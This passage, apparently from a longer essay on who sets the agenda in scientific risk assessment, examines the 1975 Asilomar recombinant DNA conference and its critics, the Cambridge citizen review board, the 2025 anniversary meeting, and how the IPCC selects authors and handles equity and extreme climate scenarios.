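The National Academy of Sciences' *Program, International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) consists of technical sessions, apart from one talk on public policy and an evening session with lawyers. That evening a law professor warned the scientists that they could be liable for injuries and that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. Fredrickson thinks the warning made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they approved the organisers' statement with only four or five votes against, one of them from James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

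The conference did not discuss biological weapons. Three months later Baltimore (1975) wrote about the omission to Fred Iklé, who had studied accidental nuclear explosions at RAND and now ran the US arms control agency. Baltimore explained that the organisers had been "more concerned about the potential public health consequences" of current research. He thought the 1972 treaty against biological weapons probably covered the new techniques, but he asked Iklé to confirm this.

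The treaty offered weak protection. The Soviet Union had signed it but was secretly expanding a huge biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering. Better laboratory containment would not have stopped that programme.

The organisers also left out the social uses of genetic engineering, such as gene therapy, genetic screening and modified crops. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, answered that these were still far in the future, whereas scientists were ready to do the experiments in question. With only three days, the organisers decided that the other issues could wait until they became "imminent and estimable". They already knew of these issues. In 1970 Berg had dined at the Singers' house with Leon Kass, who would soon publish a widely read article on the social consequences of the new biology, and the two later corresponded about the subject.

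### Control or agreement

Sociologists and historians have offered a less flattering explanation. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that the conference set the pattern for later policy by treating the issues as technical, which put biomedical researchers at the centre of every decision. She thought this served the interests of leading scientists and the emerging biotechnology industry.

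At least in 1975, scientists' own interests are more likely than industry's to have shaped which dangers they feared. The technique had no practical applications yet, and few company employees attended the Asilomar conference. Commercial interest grew soon afterwards. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* describes molecular biologists giving briefings on Wall Street while Stanford and the University of California applied for patents.

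Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) that once scientists narrow a question to the risks they know best, the public must defer to them, and anyone who raises a wider concern appears not to understand the science. They think the later fights over genetically modified crops reopened questions that Asilomar had closed, including the effects on farmers, biodiversity and food security. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut adds that the conference's legacy was this approach to self-regulation rather than any particular rule.

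They overstate one point when they write that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale never came up. The summary statement warned of serious problems from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and told scientists not to grow more than ten litres of cultures that might make harmful products. Still, the conference did not work out how such problems would arise, so the idea remained, in Okruhlik's terms, an undeveloped rival theory.

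Berg defended the narrow agenda by arguing that it made agreement possible. The participants disagreed sharply about the hazards, but all wanted the research to continue and none wanted outsiders to write the rules. He saw no such common interest in disputes about embryos or gene therapy, where people hold incompatible moral views, and thought only majority rule could settle those disputes. He also believed the scientists had won public trust by raising the alarm themselves and letting journalists watch.

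His explanation largely agrees with his critics', since he too says that the scientists wanted to keep control of the rules. They disagree about whether scientists were entitled to that control. Senator Edward Kennedy thought they were not, and complained that they were making public policy "in private". The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky suggested that the organisers could have invited environmental groups and specialists in workers' health, but admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues.

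Some molecular biologists agreed with the critics at the time. On the third day of the conference, staff handed out an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists. Its nine signatories worked at Harvard, MIT and Boston University, and included the leader of the first team to isolate a gene. They wrote that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely by themselves, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The signatories had much the same training as the attendees, so their politics probably explains their disagreement better than their discipline.

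Britain provides some evidence that membership can affect policy. Unlike American committees, its advisory committee on genetic engineering included trade union representatives of laboratory workers. According to Wright, British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978, but the two converged once governments began to worry about falling behind foreign competitors. The union representatives seem to have made a difference only until economic pressure grew.

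### The hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, discussed the danger themselves when Harvard decided to build a laboratory for moderate-risk experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci and the city council held two crowded public hearings in the summer of 1976. Vellucci warned that the scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. The council asked the universities to suspend the riskier work for three months, and the city appointed a board of eight citizens to review it. Four members were women, and the board included a nurse, a structural engineer and a heating-oil dealer, but no molecular biologist.

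Most of the alarm was still about an organism escaping, but local critics were more sceptical than the Asilomar scientists that a university would contain it. They pointed out that ants had infested Harvard's biology building for years and could walk in and out of a sealed room. This added institutional failure to the list of dangers, because even good rules do little in a badly run building.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH's rules, with extra safeguards. It wanted universities to check whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines, and a city committee to oversee the work. The council made these recommendations law the next month.

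The board had a very different make-up from the Asilomar conference and reached a similar conclusion about the hazard, but it cared more about workers and enforcement. This is a weak test of whether ordinary people would have feared different dangers, because the city had asked the board only about public health and the board learned much of what it knew from scientists. Its members did write that society also needed a broad debate about the ethics of genetic research.

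### Asilomar as a model

People worried about AI later took an interest in Asilomar. Katja Grace, who later surveyed AI authors, studied it for Yudkowsky's institute in *The Asilomar Conference*. She was looking for lessons about preparing for new risks, "especially those from AI". In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference on AI at the same centre and called the resulting list the Asilomar AI Principles.

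For the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy organised a much broader meeting about biotechnology. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* puts attendance at 300 people from six continents. Fifty of them were "Next Generation Leaders", including Kosmehl (2025), who works for Save Our Seeds, a campaign critical of genetically modified crops. ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes agricultural biotechnology, welcomed the inclusion this time of Africans, artists, industry and civil society groups.

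The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists biological weapons and the release of modified organisms beyond containment on the agenda. These were the two main subjects that the organisers had set aside in 1975. The agenda also included AI, research on dangerous germs and the economics of biotechnology.

Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that Campos told the audience the organisers had brought these people together partly to address criticisms of the first conference. The organisers therefore widened the membership and the topics for the same reason, so the new agenda cannot be attributed to the new participants. Fifty years of arguments about crops, weapons and gene therapy had also made those topics hard to leave out, whoever attended.

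The technology had spread as well. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that very few people did this kind of work in 1975, so it could be kept more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widely available, and even a unanimous vote at Asilomar would not bind most of the people who use them.

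## Climate scientists and the IPCC's rules on authorship

Paul Berg chose the guests for Asilomar himself, but climate scientists follow written rules on who assesses their subject. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body with 195 member states, publishes a review of climate research every five to seven years. Its three working groups cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation (how people adjust to a changed climate), and mitigation (cutting emissions). Volunteer authors assess published studies and do no new research for the reports. In 1990 nearly all of them were men from rich countries, and although the subject has stayed the same, the split by gender and region is now much closer to even.

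### How the IPCC chooses authors

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors for IPCC reports. The panel's Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, makes the final choice. For the seventh report, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 people from 3,771 nominees.

In the IPCC's early days, authors often joined after a phone call from a friend or colleague. Now, Bureau members first mark their preferred candidates, and staff then draft a list that balances these preferences against set criteria. Under the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*, author teams should have a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic expertise, a mix of regions, some newcomers and some veterans, and gender balance. Each chapter should have at least one lead author from a developing country, and normally two or more. No discipline has a guaranteed share. Ko Barrett, then a vice-chair of the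 panel, said it had no overall quotas for gender or nationality either, because expertise had to come first (Tandon, 2023, *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, Carbon Brief).

Tandon counted authors for every main report since 1990 and extended the count in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (2025). The last column below gives official figures, including those for the fifth report, which Leonzon reported in *UN Climate Panel Recruits More Experts from Developing World* (2010).

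| Report | Women | Working in the global south | From developing or transition countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | 8% | 11% | – |
| Fifth, 2013–14 | 25% | – | 30% |
| Sixth, 2021–23 | 33% | 38% | 44% |
| Seventh, due by 2029 | 46% | 42% | 51% |

The official count is higher partly because it includes countries "in transition", mostly former communist states. The count also depends on whether people are classified by citizenship or workplace. Half of the seventh report's authors are citizens of countries in the global south, but only 42% work there. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst with French and Algerian citizenship, first applied through France, where she lives. Officials told her the competition would be extremely tough, so she arranged for Algeria to nominate her instead, with French support.

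A regional total can also combine people with opposed interests. The global south's share of the seventh report's authors includes thirteen people who work at Saudi institutions, one of them at the oil company Saudi Aramco. It also includes seven from the University of the West Indies, which draws many of its students from islands threatened by rising seas.

The rules cover only the formal posts. Chapter teams can invite contributing authors to supply a graph or a few paragraphs, and tend to ask colleagues. In the first four assessments, about 90% of these contributors came from industrialised countries. Anyone with the right expertise can volunteer to review a draft, but only 11% of reviewers for the fifth report came from developing countries, down from 15% for the fourth.

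### Influence within the author teams

IPCC authors from different countries may have trained at the same institutions. In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2016), Esteve Corbera and three colleagues traced where the fifth report's mitigation authors had studied and worked, and who had published with whom. American and British institutions dominated the authors' training. A small number of authors regularly wrote together. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central to the network, and humanities scholars were almost absent. Corbera and his colleagues doubted that wider geographic participation would bring as many new viewpoints as people had assumed.

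This is a good reason to treat region and training separately. An Indian economist with a doctorate from an American university may have more in common professionally with her old classmates than with a sociologist in Delhi. But the study mapped careers and co-authorship, which are only indirect evidence of what people think, and two economists from the same department can still disagree about what rich countries owe poor ones.

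In *Climate for women in climate science* (2018), Miriam Gay-Antaki and Diana Liverman asked over 100 women who had written for the IPCC about their experience. According to The Hindu, 87% reported a positive experience, but 60% said that a few scientists controlled the discussion and writing. Popular Science's *The UN Climate Panel needs more women* reports that 14% saw their gender as a barrier to taking part, 14% their command of English, and 9% their race or ethnicity. One African woman wrote that she was confident, qualified and fluent in English, but that her team had never listened to her.

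Gay-Antaki and Liverman surveyed only women, so they could not tell how many men also felt shut out by a few dominant colleagues. The IPCC's task group on gender later surveyed both men and women, and 533 people replied. Among them, 39% of the women said others had ignored them because of their gender, compared with 5% of the men. More than a third of both sexes thought male scientists dominated the discussions. Debra Roberts, who co-chaired the second working group for the sixth report, told Tandon there was "a big difference between achieving better numbers and actually having agency".

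Unlike the two surveys, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) measured changes to the text, using the summary of the 2022 mitigation report. Governments had sent 4,954 comments on the draft. Crippa and Bayer linked 3,646 of them to the chapter teams responsible for the passages concerned and checked whether the authors had changed each passage in response. They allowed for the fact that some governments write better comments and some passages attract more changes.

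A government's comment had an estimated 43% chance of leading to a change when no academic on the author team worked in that country, and a 63% chance when academics working there made up about a third of the team. If American academics made up 10% of every team, the United States' success rate would rise by about 7 percentage points, or 38 extra successes among its 540 comments. Authors employed by ministries and companies showed no clear tendency to favour their own governments.

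Crippa and Bayer think academics benefit from pleasing a government that funds research and makes appointments. But when they showed 167 past authors invented comments attributed to countries at random, the authors did not favour comments from their own country. Crippa and Bayer suggest that favouritism is harder to justify when one person decides alone. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect. Alternatively, officials may consult the same national experts and studies as their country's authors, so their real comments seem sensible to those authors whichever country is named. Either way, a team's nationality would affect the text, but shared sources could have this effect without favouritism.

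### Adaptation and loss and damage

The IPCC's coverage of adaptation grew over the same years as the share of its authors who were women or from the global South. In the early 1990s, many campaigners considered talk of adaptation defeatist because it seemed to accept that efforts to cut emissions would fail. The first report treated adaptation mainly as coastal protection and resource management. The 2001 report had a full chapter on adaptation, and the 2014 report had four.

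The change in authors cannot explain all of this. Governments approve a report's chapter headings before the Bureau picks the authors, so new authors could decide what to write under a heading but usually not which headings to include. Developing countries had also been asking in the UN climate talks for help with adaptation, and won special funds for it in 2001. Meanwhile, researchers were publishing far more about adaptation, and the effects of warming were becoming easier to observe.

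The order of events is clearer for loss and damage, the harm that people cannot or do not avoid by adapting. In 1991 Vanuatu, on behalf of small island states, proposed that industrialised countries pay into an insurance fund for damage from rising seas, but those countries refused. The subject entered the formal UN negotiations in 2007, and the UN set up a mechanism for it in 2013. The IPCC gave it little space until a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, which discussed it in a separate box. In February 2022 the IPCC's second working group described widespread "losses and damages", using the plural to distinguish the observed harm from the political dispute over who should pay. That November governments agreed to create a fund.

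Diplomats from vulnerable countries were thus a quarter of a century ahead of the IPCC. Much of the research on the subject began only after negotiations had made it important, so the "new evidence" was partly a result of diplomatic pressure. In February 2025, governments approved an outline for the seventh report that includes a chapter on responses to losses and damages. The IPCC didn't appoint the people who will write it until August, so the choice of authors is even less likely to explain this latest change.

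Representation still mattered, though in this case it mattered most among the negotiators. Vanuatu's diplomats raised the subject because their country was in danger, much as Crawford's argument from exposure would predict.

### The price of a life

Authors had a more visible influence on how the IPCC dealt with equity. For the 1995 report, a team led by the British economist David Pearce tried to put a price on the harm from climate change. They valued a life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones, because economists usually base such figures on what people can pay to reduce a risk of death. A flood that killed 1,000 people would therefore count as a loss of $1.5 billion in the Netherlands but $150 million in Bangladesh.

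Developing countries objected, and approval of the report stalled. In their summary, the governments eventually stated that there was no consensus on how to value lives across countries, but the figures stayed in the chapter. Tariq Banuri, a Pakistani economist, was the lead author of a chapter on equity in the same volume. Pearce and Banuri were both economists, so nationality may partly explain their different emphases. But their chapters also had different assignments, and a London campaign group was among Pearce's fiercest critics.

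Government pressure has sometimes removed material about equity as well. In 2014 the draft summary of the mitigation report included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Several governments feared that these would be used against them in the coming negotiations, and the figures were cut from the final summary.

In 2022 the second working group's summary named colonialism as one cause of people's vulnerability to climate change, which no earlier IPCC summary had done. Women made up about 40% of that group, a larger share than in the other two, and its chapter teams combined natural and social scientists. The timing is consistent with the group's make-up having influenced the summary. But the change could also reflect the research available to IPCC authors, who can assess only what others have written. By then, social scientists outside the IPCC had published a great deal on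 colonialism and vulnerability.

The IPCC's dependence on published work limits what new members can do. The sixth report's mitigation pathways came from computer models of the economy and energy, most of them from a few institutes in Europe, the United States and Japan. Tejal Kanitkar and two colleagues in India later examined 556 of these pathways and found that average incomes in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia remained below the world average even in 2050. A Kenyan author who considered this unfair could criticise the pathways, but she could not assess African alternatives if nobody had built them.

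### *Climate Endgame* and the neglect of extremes

Some researchers complain that the IPCC's broad consensus leaves out the worst outcomes. The 2007 sea-level projections show how this can happen. Scientists had seen glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speed up, but their models could not reproduce the change, and the authors did not agree on how to estimate it. The authors therefore projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century and noted that this range excluded any further acceleration in ice flow. Readers who missed that note could easily mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case.

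In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that researchers had dangerously neglected the possibility of global collapse or human extinction from climate change. Kemp had written *Democratising Risk* with Cremer the year before. *Climate Endgame* cited a count showing that IPCC reports mentioned warming of 3°C or more less often than its likelihood would justify. Kemp and his colleagues attributed the focus on lower warming to the UN's targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, a scientific culture that avoids sounding alarmist, and the IPCC's need for consensus. They wanted the IPCC to produce a special report on catastrophic climate change.

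Kemp and his colleagues described something close to a systemic failure. In one scenario with high emissions and a large population, about two billion people would live in extreme heat by 2070, in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. About 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Crop failures might then lead to migration and war, and a weakened society might not recover from a separate disaster such as a pandemic. As with Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, the last step, from widespread suffering to permanent collapse, is the hardest to establish.

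Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers had, if anything, overused extreme scenarios. Many studies assumed a huge expansion of coal that had become implausible, and the IPCC had judged such high emissions unlikely. They did not object to studying catastrophe, but thought exaggerating it could also lead to bad decisions. Kemp's team answered that severe warming does not require extreme emissions, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected.

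The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 3°C, with roughly a one in twenty chance of more than 5°C. Even moderate emissions could therefore lead to a very hot world. But a study that assumes both extreme emissions and a very sensitive climate describes a much less likely future than one that assumes only a very sensitive climate.

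A more diverse author team would not necessarily pay more attention to such cases. *Climate Endgame* had eleven authors, of whom only three were women and only one, Chi Xu of Nanjing University, worked in the global south. By both measures, the team was less diverse than the one that wrote the sixth IPCC report. Within the IPCC, the first working group has consistently had the smallest share of southern authors. Yet in 2021 it warned that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 with very high emissions. The group's subject, which includes ice sheets, explains this warning more simply than its membership does.

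Participation by vulnerable countries may have drawn attention away from high temperatures. Small island states campaigned for the 1.5°C target, and in 2015 governments invited the IPCC to report on it. These states were also concerned about disaster, since moderate warming could be the worst case for an atoll two metres above the sea. Kemp's team had to look at much higher temperatures because they were asking what might destroy civilisation everywhere.

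The IPCC has not commissioned the special report that Kemp and his colleagues wanted. But the outline for the seventh assessment gives the first working group a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and unlikely events with severe effects. Governments approved this chapter at the same meeting as the one on losses and damages, again before the Bureau had chosen the authors.
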